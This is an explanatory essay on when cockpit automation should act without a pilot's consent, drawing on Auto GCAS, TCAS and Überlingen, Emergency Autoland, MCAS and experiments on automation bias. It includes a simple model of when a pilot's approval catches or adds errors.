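*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This is the Air Force's latest figure. The laboratory had earlier counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin now counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, which may include a newer case. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of the company's Israeli branch put the count at 12 aircraft and at least 13 pilots.

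Before the system entered service, Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reported a projection that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16. It has already saved more than 10 people and nearly 14 aircraft. Mapes, whose research helped win approval for the system, estimated that each dollar spent on it would preserve $65 worth of aircraft, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units.

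Each credited save depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, which is not always certain. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese F-16 pilot who passed out under high g in December 2025, in an aircraft without Auto GCAS. He fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's repeated radio calls woke him. Few people would choose to rely on a wingman, but if the system had been on board and pulled the aircraft up, it would probably have been credited with a save, even though the pilot woke without it.

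Taiwan lost another F-16 a month later. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the pilot had reported a mission computer fault that stopped him from seeing his flight path or altitude. Taiwan's air force asked the United States to install Auto GCAS faster, which is difficult on older jets with analogue flight controls. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the loss should not be blamed on the missing system, because Auto GCAS uses data from the mission computer and could not have worked if that computer had failed. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will follow the Air Force and begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

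### Orders to climb or descend

McDaniel concluded that "the system should not command the pilot," but civil aviation has made an exception for the collision-avoidance system TCAS. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates when each will pass closest. If a collision looks likely, it issues a resolution advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds beforehand, ordering the pilot to climb, descend or limit the rate of either. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one orders a climb and the other a descent.

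The designers assumed that a pilot would start to respond within five seconds and aim for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the order comes 25 seconds before two aircraft at the same height would meet, a five-second response leaves each 20 seconds to move about 500 feet, so they pass 1,000 feet apart. If both crews wait 15 seconds, they pass only 500 feet apart. If one crew goes the wrong way at the same rate, the aircraft stay at the same height as each other.

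That happened above Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet. The Zurich controller was working alone at two workstations, with his main radar system in a reduced mode for maintenance, and he noticed the conflict late. The events then took less than 45 seconds:

1. The controller told the Tupolev to descend, and its crew began to do so.
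2. About seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.
3. The 757's crew followed TCAS.
4. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS orders, repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew had heard both commands and continued down.
5. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS order, and everyone on board both of them died.

The German investigators blamed the controller's late intervention and the Tupolev crew's decision to continue descending against the TCAS order. They also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. In January 2001, a similar conflict of orders had nearly caused two Japan Airlines aircraft to collide, and the last-second manoeuvre had injured about 100 people. International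 procedures now require the crew to follow a TCAS order even if it contradicts the controller's instructions, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

This rule exists partly because crews have little time, but also because each crew's safety depends on what the other crew does. The Tupolev's crew had thirty-six seconds, which was enough to compare two orders. But nobody had told them that the other aircraft's TCAS had ordered a descent, and without knowing that, they could compare the orders carefully and still fly into its path. If both crews can decide for themselves whether to follow TCAS, neither can rely on the coordination that makes its orders safe.

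The system issues the advisory without being asked, but the pilots normally still fly the manoeuvre. On some newer Airbus aircraft, beginning with the A380 in 2009, the autopilot can fly it too. The pilots can disconnect the autopilot, as they can during any other autopilot manoeuvre.

### Landing for a pilot who cannot respond

Emergency Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, takes over a decision that concurrence would normally leave with the crew: where to land. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways to activate it:

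- A pilot or passenger presses a button.
- The system detects erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and checks for a response from the pilot. If there is none, it activates.
- A separate function called Emergency Descent Mode brings the aircraft down, usually after a loss of cabin pressure. Autoland then checks for a response and activates if there is none.

The two automatic routes follow McDaniel's rule that a machine must query an incapacitated pilot before taking over. Once active, the system broadcasts a distress call and waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic. It chooses an airport based on weather, wind, runway length and whether there is a control tower, then flies there and lands. EASA's *Emergency Autoland* describes a certification test in which a Daher TBM 940 landed, stopped and shut down without pilot intervention.

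According to the FAA, Autoland chooses an airport without checking notices of closed or shortened runways, and it does not avoid other traffic or change its route on a controller's instruction. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns. The Air Current, an aviation news site, adds that Autoland cannot abandon an approach and try again.

Garmin and the regulators accepted these limits because they assumed that nobody on board could fly. Garmin's Phil Straub told The Air Current that without a pilot the chance of a good outcome was "really quite low", and that the company could therefore certify the system to a lower standard of reliability than an airliner's automatic landing system. Whether a lower standard is acceptable depends on who would otherwise be flying. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland failed once in every 100 activations. It would be far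 safer than having no pilot if nine in ten such flights would otherwise crash, but a hundred times as dangerous as leaving two healthy pilots to fly if they would lose the aircraft once in 10,000 similar emergencies.

A passenger can sometimes land the plane when the pilot cannot. *NTSB* (2026), a report in Aviation International News, is about a passenger who safely landed a King Air C90A in 2024 after the pilot had a cardiac arrest. But hardly anyone would count on having such a passenger aboard.

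Autoland's first real use did not fit Garmin's assumption, because the pilots were conscious throughout. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, that the pilots put on their oxygen masks and the emergency systems engaged automatically. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, and landed the aircraft.

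According to the operator, the crew deliberately left the system on and monitored it, prepared to take control if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and had to either keep the whole system on or cancel it entirely. The aircraft's manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but the operator cited the pilot's emergency authority under section 91.3.

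The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account. A pilot flying nearby had recorded one of them saying on the radio that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. Somebody else replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequencies. The controller described the aircraft as having no radio and closed the airport to other traffic.

According to the FAA's description, Autoland should have checked for a response after the descent, and any input would have kept it from activating. The operator's statement does not mention this check. The crew may have ignored it on purpose or missed it while dealing with their masks. If they ignored it, they agreed to the landing by staying silent, but if they missed it, they agreed only after Autoland activated, by not cancelling it.

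The pilots were also supervising a system that nobody had designed to be supervised. Its manual did not mention that the system could not abandon a landing and try again. The Air Current judged that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had failed, whether or not they had the information they needed. Garmin said it was learning from the event, and the FAA said it was investigating.

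As late as October 2026, Daleo (2026) counted that flight as the only recorded real-world activation in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. By then the system was available on more than 15 models, as Walsh (2026) also reported in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any failure rate, so confidence in Autoland still has to come from its test programme.

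### What the accepted exceptions have in common

McDaniel thought the highest levels of automation suited functions that were reliable and not very critical. These exceptions are as critical as any function on an aircraft, but he left room for them elsewhere. He wrote that if a pilot would need too long to recover from a failure, the system must put itself into a safe state until the pilot can take control. The same reasoning applies when the pilot has failed.

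| | Time available | Goal | Evidence of reliability | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope protection | Seconds | Stay within set limits | Certification and decades of airline service | Easy on Boeing aircraft, awkward on Airbus |
| Auto GCAS | A second or two | Miss the ground | Flight tests and at least 11 aircraft saved | Pilot override |
| TCAS orders | 15 to 35 seconds | Pass above or below the other aircraft | Long service, with rules that changed after 2002 | Refuse if obeying would be dangerous |
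| Emergency Autoland | Often many minutes | Choose an airport and land | Tests and one real landing | Cancel the whole function |

In three of the four cases, the machine has little time and a goal that instruments can measure. Whether a fighter clears a ridge, for example, does not depend on a judgment such as how much a longer runway is worth. The pilot can normally override the system in a way that training covers. Airbus's firm limits allow this least, since a pilot cannot exceed them simply by pulling harder.

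Emergency Autoland is a poor match in several ways. One of its broadcasts over Colorado announced a landing in 19 minutes, ample time for a conscious crew to approve a route. Its goal includes a choice that needs judgement, and its makers certified it to a lower standard than comparable airline equipment. The justification for letting it act alone is that there may be nobody to ask. That no longer applies once a capable pilot is watching, and the system would then be safer if it submitted its chosen airport for approval and let the crew use the radio.

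### MCAS, an exception that failed

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also had a narrow goal. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s. At high angles of attack, these engines made the nose rise more readily than regulators allowed. MCAS corrected this by turning the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off.

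The original version of MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes. Each activation could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, at about 0.27 degrees a second. MCAS stopped if the pilot reversed the movement with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds later if the vane still showed a high angle. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

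Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual. It reasoned that the system would seldom activate, and that a fault would look like a runaway stabiliser, which crews already had a procedure for handling by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor and trimming by hand. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a pilot would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds. MCAS could move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees within ten. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic.

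McDaniel estimates that a pilot attending to something else normally takes "several seconds" to respond, so four seconds left little time to spare even in an otherwise quiet cockpit. But a false reading from the vane also made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced these alerts. MCAS also kept stopping and starting, so the symptoms differed from the runaway that pilots had practised.

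On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Boeing and the FAA then reminded crews of the runaway stabiliser procedure, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. On 10 March 2019 a vane failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

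MCAS therefore had a narrow goal but lacked two other features of the accepted exceptions. A single failed sensor could trigger it, and the crew either did not know how to stop it or could not do so in time. It was also unclear whether the function had to act so forcefully. The Lion Air aircraft was not about to stall, and MCAS had created the emergency that left the crew so little time.

Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft for 20 months or more. The redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020 changed the function in several ways:

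- MCAS now compares both vanes and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high.
- It can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilot cannot counter it with the control column alone.
- The manuals describe it, and pilots must practise handling it in a simulator before flying the aircraft.

MCAS still acts without the pilot's agreement. Under the third change, though, a pilot who sees the nose drop can pull back on the column and keep control before working out what has gone wrong.

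## Does a pilot's agreement catch the machine's errors?

A pilot's agreement sometimes catches the machine's errors, but not reliably. In simulator experiments, pilots and students accepted much of the bad advice they received, even when the correct information was on the screen. People also reject good advice, so a pilot who must approve a machine's proposals can add errors as well as remove them. Concurrence makes a flight safer only if the pilot is good enough at telling good advice from bad.

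Much of the research concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice or lack of warnings instead of checking other evidence. Suppose cloud has closed airport B since the last report, and the captain accepts the route there without asking for a newer report. Following wrong advice like this is a commission error. If the oil pressure in the remaining engine falls and nobody notices because no alarm sounds, the crew have made an omission error. Concurrence can prevent only commission errors, because in an omission error the machine proposes nothing for the pilot to refuse.

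### Students with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on whether people watch their instruments less closely when a computer is monitoring them too. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed others when a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events in all.

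Half the students had an aid that was supposed to announce each event and tell them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could check any instruction elsewhere on the screen.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
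|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The entry in the last column of the third row follows from Skitka's totals. Students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow, so she appears to have given them full marks.

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3 per cent of them. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Skitka's discussion gives 65 per cent as their accuracy on the events the aid did not flag, but her averages put it at 59 per cent. Aviation Today, which covered the experiment, correctly gives 65 per cent as the error rate for wrong instructions.

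Overconfidence in the aid does not explain these errors, because the students underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of the wrong instructions.

The aid still helped overall, since students who had it got about five more events right than those without it. But the aid acting alone would have got 88 of the 100 events right. The students corrected between five and six of its twelve failures and mishandled about five of its 88 successes, so together they scored less than one point higher than the aid would have alone.

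These percentages may not apply to an airline cockpit. The aid failed once every five and a half minutes, and nobody's life depended on the result. Professional pilots have more training and more to lose, but they might also check less if their aid failed only once a year. Skitka also scored the silent events leniently, counting any response, even the wrong button, as a sign that the student had noticed.

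Her next experiment tested some obvious remedies. It used 144 students, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot helped to watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. On average the crews followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and neither a second person nor the prompt made a significant difference. The training they received beforehand did:

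| What the trainer told them | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid against the instruments | 3.31 |
| People tend to make these two errors, and here is how to avoid them | 2.59 |

Only the third group did significantly better, and it still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. The training did not reduce omission errors. With only 48 pairs, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the second person, but it should have detected a large one. Designers therefore have little reason to expect that a reminder beside the "GO" button will make the captain check the route.

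### Pilots and a false fire message

Professional pilots made the same kind of error in trials that Aviation Today described. They flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire. In flight, the alerting system falsely announced a fire while the other indicators showed nothing wrong, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

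A fire message is more urgent than a suggested airport, and pilots expect emergencies in a simulator, where shutting down a healthy engine endangers no one. On a real flight they might look at the other indicators for longer. The trial also had no group that faced the same decision without the message, so it can't separate the effect of automation from that of any alarm. It does show that pilots' beliefs about checking are a poor guide to what they do.

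Aviation Today also mentioned an experiment by other researchers on an engine problem. In it, 25 per cent of the pilots with paper checklists shut an engine down, compared with 75 per cent of crews whose electronic checklists sensed the state of the aircraft. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the equipment, because both groups faced the same problem.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots check more by holding them accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. When they reexamined the data, they found that pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so airlines could not count on getting the same result by telling crews they were responsible.

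The pilots also tended to "remember" signs that had never appeared, because they expected to see them with that problem. After an incident, a captain may therefore sincerely report having checked a proposal when nothing on the screen confirmed it.

### The same poor route, offered in three ways

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes the experiment most like the diversion over the sea. Thirty airline pilots rerouted imaginary flights to avoid storms. Each used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version, and talked aloud while working through four cases.

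In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio had thunderstorms ahead. If the pilot set limits of no turbulence and no rain, the program proposed an eastern route that passed between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together. The researchers had chosen this case because the program treated the forecast as certain and so did not account for this danger.

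Smith and McCoy (1991), in *Enroute Flight Planning*, gave early counts of how many pilots chose the poor route:

| Version | What the program did | Pilots who chose the poor route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | Worked out time, fuel and altitudes for a route that the pilot drew | 1 of 7 |
| On request | Also found a route within the pilot's limits when asked | 0 of 9 |
| Automatic | Also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem | 4 of 10 |

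All four pilots in the automatic group later agreed that their choice had been very poor. With so few pilots, luck could explain part of the difference. If the version had no effect, at least four of the five poor choices would still fall in the automatic group in about one in 18 such experiments.

In this case, the pilots in the automatic group looked beyond the program's proposal and examined more kinds of route than the other groups did. One of them drew a western route and rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. He accepted the eastern route, but said in the interview afterwards that he preferred a western one. The program's proposal seems to have affected how he weighed the alternatives, and a button that forces pilots to view other options would not fix that.

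The table does not show that pilots who ask for advice are better at judging it, because some of those who asked never received the bad advice. The program proposed a reasonable western route if a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain. At least one pilot asked for a perfectly smooth route and got the eastern one, but he then sketched a western route and chose that.

The other cases showed the disadvantages of working without a proposal. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who could only sketch went south of a storm, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. Three pilots in the group had not looked at the map of winds. In the third case, one pilot in this group flew around the entire storm and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route. Yet drawing a route one waypoint at a time made pilots look closely at it. In the first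 case, six of the ten noticed how near the obvious route came to a storm and left more room, while most pilots with the other versions accepted the program's route.

The pilots didn't have to fly an aircraft while planning, and they had no co-pilot or dispatcher to consult. On a real flight, another person might have questioned the eastern route, though the captain would also have had less time to study it. Because the researchers set out to find a case where the program failed, the results don't show how often such cases arise.

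### Agreeing to more than the pilot expects

*Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred automation that needed their consent, mainly because it kept them in control. They were more inclined to let the automation start actions by itself when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or were doing a less critical task. About 78 per cent had been surprised by automation at some point.

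Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether consent gave pilots the control they wanted. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Every descent contained a problem that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, had divided such problems into two types:

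- **Goal conflicts.** The clearance itself is unsuitable or impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft.
- **Implementation conflicts.** The clearance is acceptable, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, or more, or carries it out in an undesirable way.

The pilots often failed to notice the problem and let the automation go ahead, especially when they had little time. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

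*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of an error that pilots can miss when they approve a change. When a crew enter a new landing runway, some flight management systems also delete the altitude restrictions for the descent, because these may no longer apply. A pilot who has approved the new runway checks that it appears on the display, but doesn't notice the missing restrictions because there was no reason to look for them. Olson also cites a simulator study in which nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the page containing the relevant information still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

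This failure differs from the automation bias Skitka measured. Her students followed the instruction even though they could see the correct reading, whereas these pilots did not realise what they were agreeing to. More diligence might have helped the students, but the pilots needed a screen that showed the side effects of their approval, such as "three altitude restrictions will be deleted".

Olson (1999) found in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* that pilots who highly trusted air traffic control were worse at finding conflicts. Surprisingly, so were pilots who had little trust in the automation. Perhaps pilots who distrust a system use it less and so have a poorer idea of what it will do.

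Pilots in the survey were less keen on consent when they were busy, and pilots in the simulator were less able to give it properly under time pressure. A veto wouldn't necessarily work better, since a pilot who misses a conflict when asked for consent would probably also miss it during a countdown. Olson and Sarter tested only management by consent.

### When approval adds errors

Smith and McCoy criticised the principle of keeping a person "in the loop" because it does not settle how much to automate. Designers and programmers make mistakes, which is a reason to have a pilot check the computer, but pilots make mistakes too. A designer therefore has to compare how the computer, the pilot and the two together would perform in likely situations.

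A simple model shows what the comparison depends on. Let

- *p* be the probability that the machine's advice is wrong
- *d* be the probability that the pilot rejects wrong advice
- *f* be the probability that the pilot rejects good advice.

Assume for now that rejecting wrong advice always ends well, that rejecting good advice always ends badly, and that all errors cost the same. An error then happens when the machine is wrong and the pilot accepts, or when the machine is right and the pilot rejects. The error rate is

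*E* = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose that the aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the captain rejects 60 per cent of its bad advice. If the captain rejects only 1 per cent of its good advice, then

*E* = 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 2.95 per cent

which is much better than the aid's own 5 per cent. If the captain rejects 4 per cent of its good advice, then

*E* = 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 5.8 per cent

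and letting the aid act alone would be safer. The captain catches just as many bad proposals as before, but good proposals are 19 times as common, so a slight tendency to refuse them soon outweighs the benefit.

Asking the pilot improves on the machine acting alone when *E* is less than *p*:

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f* < *p*

Subtracting *p* from both sides and rearranging gives (1 − *p*)*f* < *pd*, or

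*d*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

The left side measures how well the pilot discriminates between bad and good advice. The right side is the number of good proposals for every bad one, and it grows as the machine improves:

| Machine wrong | How many times likelier the pilot must be to reject bad advice than good | Most good advice that a pilot with *d* = 60% may reject |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
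| 1% | 99 | 0.61% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.06% |

The more accurate the machine is, therefore, the better the pilot must be at telling its good proposals from its bad ones. If an aid is wrong once in a thousand times, a captain who refuses one in a thousand of its good proposals already does more harm than good. Captains may also get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer, which would make this standard even harder to meet.

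Skitka's first experiment provides rough numbers. Six of the aid's 94 instructions were wrong, so *p* was 6.4 per cent. The students rejected 35 per cent of the wrong instructions and failed to carry out 5.6 per cent of the correct ones. That makes *d*/*f* about 6, when it needed to be nearly 15. On those 94 events the students made about nine errors, compared with six for the aid alone. Many of their failures on correct instructions were probably slow responses or wrong buttons rather than deliberate refusals, but such failures also cause errors in a system that waits for someone to press a button. The students made up for this on the six events where the aid gave no instruction, but those events did not involve approving its advice.

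The other experiments give less complete figures. Six of the ten pilots in the automatic group rejected the poor route, so *d* was 60 per cent in that one case. Olson and Sarter put a conflict in every descent, so their experiment could not measure how often pilots refuse a sound clearance. To find out whether concurrence made its flights safer, an airline would need to know both how often pilots reject bad proposals and how often they refuse sound ones.

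#### Unequal costs

The model's assumptions are often too harsh on the pilot. A captain who turns down a good proposal to fly to B may go to C and land safely. A captain who rejects bad advice may, on the other hand, choose something just as bad. Let *G* be the average harm done when the pilot rejects good advice, and *H* the average harm avoided when the pilot rejects bad advice. The condition becomes

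*d*/*f* > (*G*/*H*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

For most diversions *G* is small, because several airports will do. If it is a tenth of *H* and the aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the required ratio falls from 19 to 1.9, and even the captain who rejects 4 per cent of the good advice is well worth asking. For the same reason, it makes sense to ask before firing a weapon when losing the chance to fire would do little harm and hitting the wrong target would do a great deal. For a collision-avoidance order *G* is very large, because a crew who refuse a correct order may hit the other aircraft. This is consistent with the rule that pilots must normally obey such orders.

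If nobody would certify the aid to divert an airliner without a crew, it may also be better to compare a pilot using the aid with an unaided pilot than with the machine acting alone. A pilot who would choose badly 8 per cent of the time alone still gains from an aid that reduces the rate to 5.8 per cent. Toms, Cavallaro and colleagues (1997) made this kind of comparison in *Pilot-in-the-Loop Evaluation of the Approach Procedures Expert System (APES)*. Sixteen pilots flew instrument approaches in a fighter simulator with and without an expert system that alerted them when they strayed from the procedure. With the system, they kept closer to their assigned altitudes and rated their workload lower, although some worried about relying on it too much.

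#### Shared information

So far *d*, the share of the aid's errors that the captain catches, has been a single number, but it will be lower for errors that come from data the captain also relies on, such as a wrong cloud report. Suppose half the aid's errors come from such shared data, and the captain catches only 10 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest. Overall, *d* drops to 35 per cent. If the aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a captain who rejects 1 per cent of its good advice then lowers the error rate only to 4.2 per cent, and one who rejects 2 per cent raises it to 5.15 per cent. Adding a second source of weather data could reduce errors more than having a more careful captain.

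### Helping the pilot judge

A useful cockpit change makes pilots reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice, or accept more good advice without accepting more bad advice. Making them more suspicious of all advice raises both *d* and *f* and may achieve nothing.

One proposal is for the aid to display how confident it is. Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, tested this with 45 pilots at Reese Air Force Base in Texas and 45 university students. They looked at ten still pictures of air combat and picked one of three actions for each, then did the same for six driving problems described in writing. Each person saw the system's confidence in one of four forms or, in a control group, not at all:

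| Form | Example | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Category | High, medium or low | 10.0 seconds |
| Rank | 1, 2 or 3 | 12.3 seconds |
| None | | 12.9 seconds |
| Bar | A thermometer | 14.0 seconds |
| Percentage | 75% | 14.7 seconds |

People responded fastest when the system's confidence was shown as categories, though only the students were significantly faster than the control group. No way of showing confidence improved people's choices. On the combat pictures, the pilots passed over the best option 23 per cent of the time and the students 42 per cent, whether or not they could see the system's confidence. The students had no experience of air combat and would have done better to follow the system, so they relied on it too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. They may have distrusted it or not cared about an imaginary battle.

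The experiment used still pictures on a desktop computer, so it can't show how pilots would use such a display while flying, and it was not designed to test whether people could spot bad advice. Endsley and Kiris doubted that showing probabilities was worthwhile at all. They cited an earlier experiment by Selcon in which percentages sped up decisions when one option was clearly ahead but slowed them when the options were close, which is when a pilot most needs help.

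A confidence display helps a pilot reject bad advice only if the machine is less confident when it is wrong. The flight-planning program treated the Texas forecast as certain, so it could have marked the poor route "high confidence". Showing the age of a weather report avoids this problem because the age does not depend on how well the machine estimates the reliability of its own advice.

Designers can also have the machine show the pilot the situation without giving instructions. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the two designs for handling in-flight icing in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make matters worse. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine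 had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond.

Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays were preferable unless the aid was perfectly reliable. A pilot told there is "ice on the tail" can check this against how the aircraft is handling, but a pilot told to raise the flaps has less to check. The experiment had nine pilots in each group and far more ice than crews normally meet, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

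Martin expected pilots to insist on explanations for the machine's recommendations. Experiments outside aviation suggest that an explanation can persuade people without helping them judge. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept its answer whether or not it was correct. In terms of the model, both *f* and *d* fell. An explanation is more useful if it includes a fact that the pilot can verify or a reason against the recommendation.

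Another remedy is to have pilots form their own plan before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this among other methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals, with advice from a simulated AI system. Some had to decide for themselves first, some had to ask for the advice, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these methods reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people least liked the designs that worked best. Choosing ingredients is also very different from flying on one engine, when a crew may not have time to make its own plan as well as review the machine's.

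The flight-planning experiment points to the same trade-off. Pilots who sketched their own routes sometimes looked more closely at the storms, but they also missed efficient routes that the program found at once. Asking for advice can also take too much effort. Endsley and Kiris cited a simulated flight task in which pilots did worse when they had to request an expert system's advice, because of the extra work, but did better than unaided pilots when the advice appeared automatically. A captain with several minutes to spare could reasonably choose an airport before opening the aid's ranking, but a fighter pilot under attack would not have time to decide before consulting an aid.

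In a more recent experiment, *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by helping pilots earlier. They studied 32 professional pilots making diversion decisions, and compared an AI system that recommended an airport with one that supported the pilots throughout, as they gathered and assessed information. The continuous support helped pilots reason forward from the situation and consider factors the system had left out. When the researchers combined it with recommendations, the pilots also decided faster, but the combination could disrupt their reasoning.

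On the flight over the sea, such a system could show the captain the short runway at A and the ageing weather report for B while both engines were still running. The captain might then have asked for a new report before an engine failed, and would have some basis for disagreeing when the aid ranked B first.

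## Does the flight record support keeping a person in charge?

The flight record supports keeping capable pilots on board and giving them the power to act. It gives weaker support to requiring their agreement before a machine acts, because hardly any of the evidence comes from flights on which a pilot approved or refused a computer's proposal. The record is also lopsided, because investigators count the accidents pilots cause but almost nobody counts the ones they prevent.

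### Accidents and uncounted successes

Accident counts look bad for pilots. In *Future Flight Decks* (1998), Arbuckle, Abbott and colleagues at NASA's Langley centre reproduced Boeing figures that name the flight crew as the primary cause of 71.7 per cent of the airliner losses from 1987 to 1996 whose cause was known. Causes were known for 71 per cent of losses, so crews were the established primary cause of about half of all losses. The researchers added that investigators who blamed pilot error typically did not analyse why the pilots had erred, and that design, training or maintenance had almost always contributed.

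An averted accident usually leaves no comparable entry. Suppose the captain over the sea asks for a newer weather report, learns that cloud has closed airport B, and lands at C. Accident statistics will not include the flight, and the captain will probably think of the decision as ordinary work. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues interviewed pilots and controllers for NASA and found that people seldom reported such adjustments because they saw them as part of the job (*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, 2019).

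Holbrook and colleagues compared the problem to one the statistician Abraham Wald solved in the Second World War. Officers wanted to armour bombers where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Wald realised that aircraft hit in the other places had not come back, so those places needed the armour. Accident investigators have the opposite sample. They examine the flights that failed and learn little about what kept the others safe.

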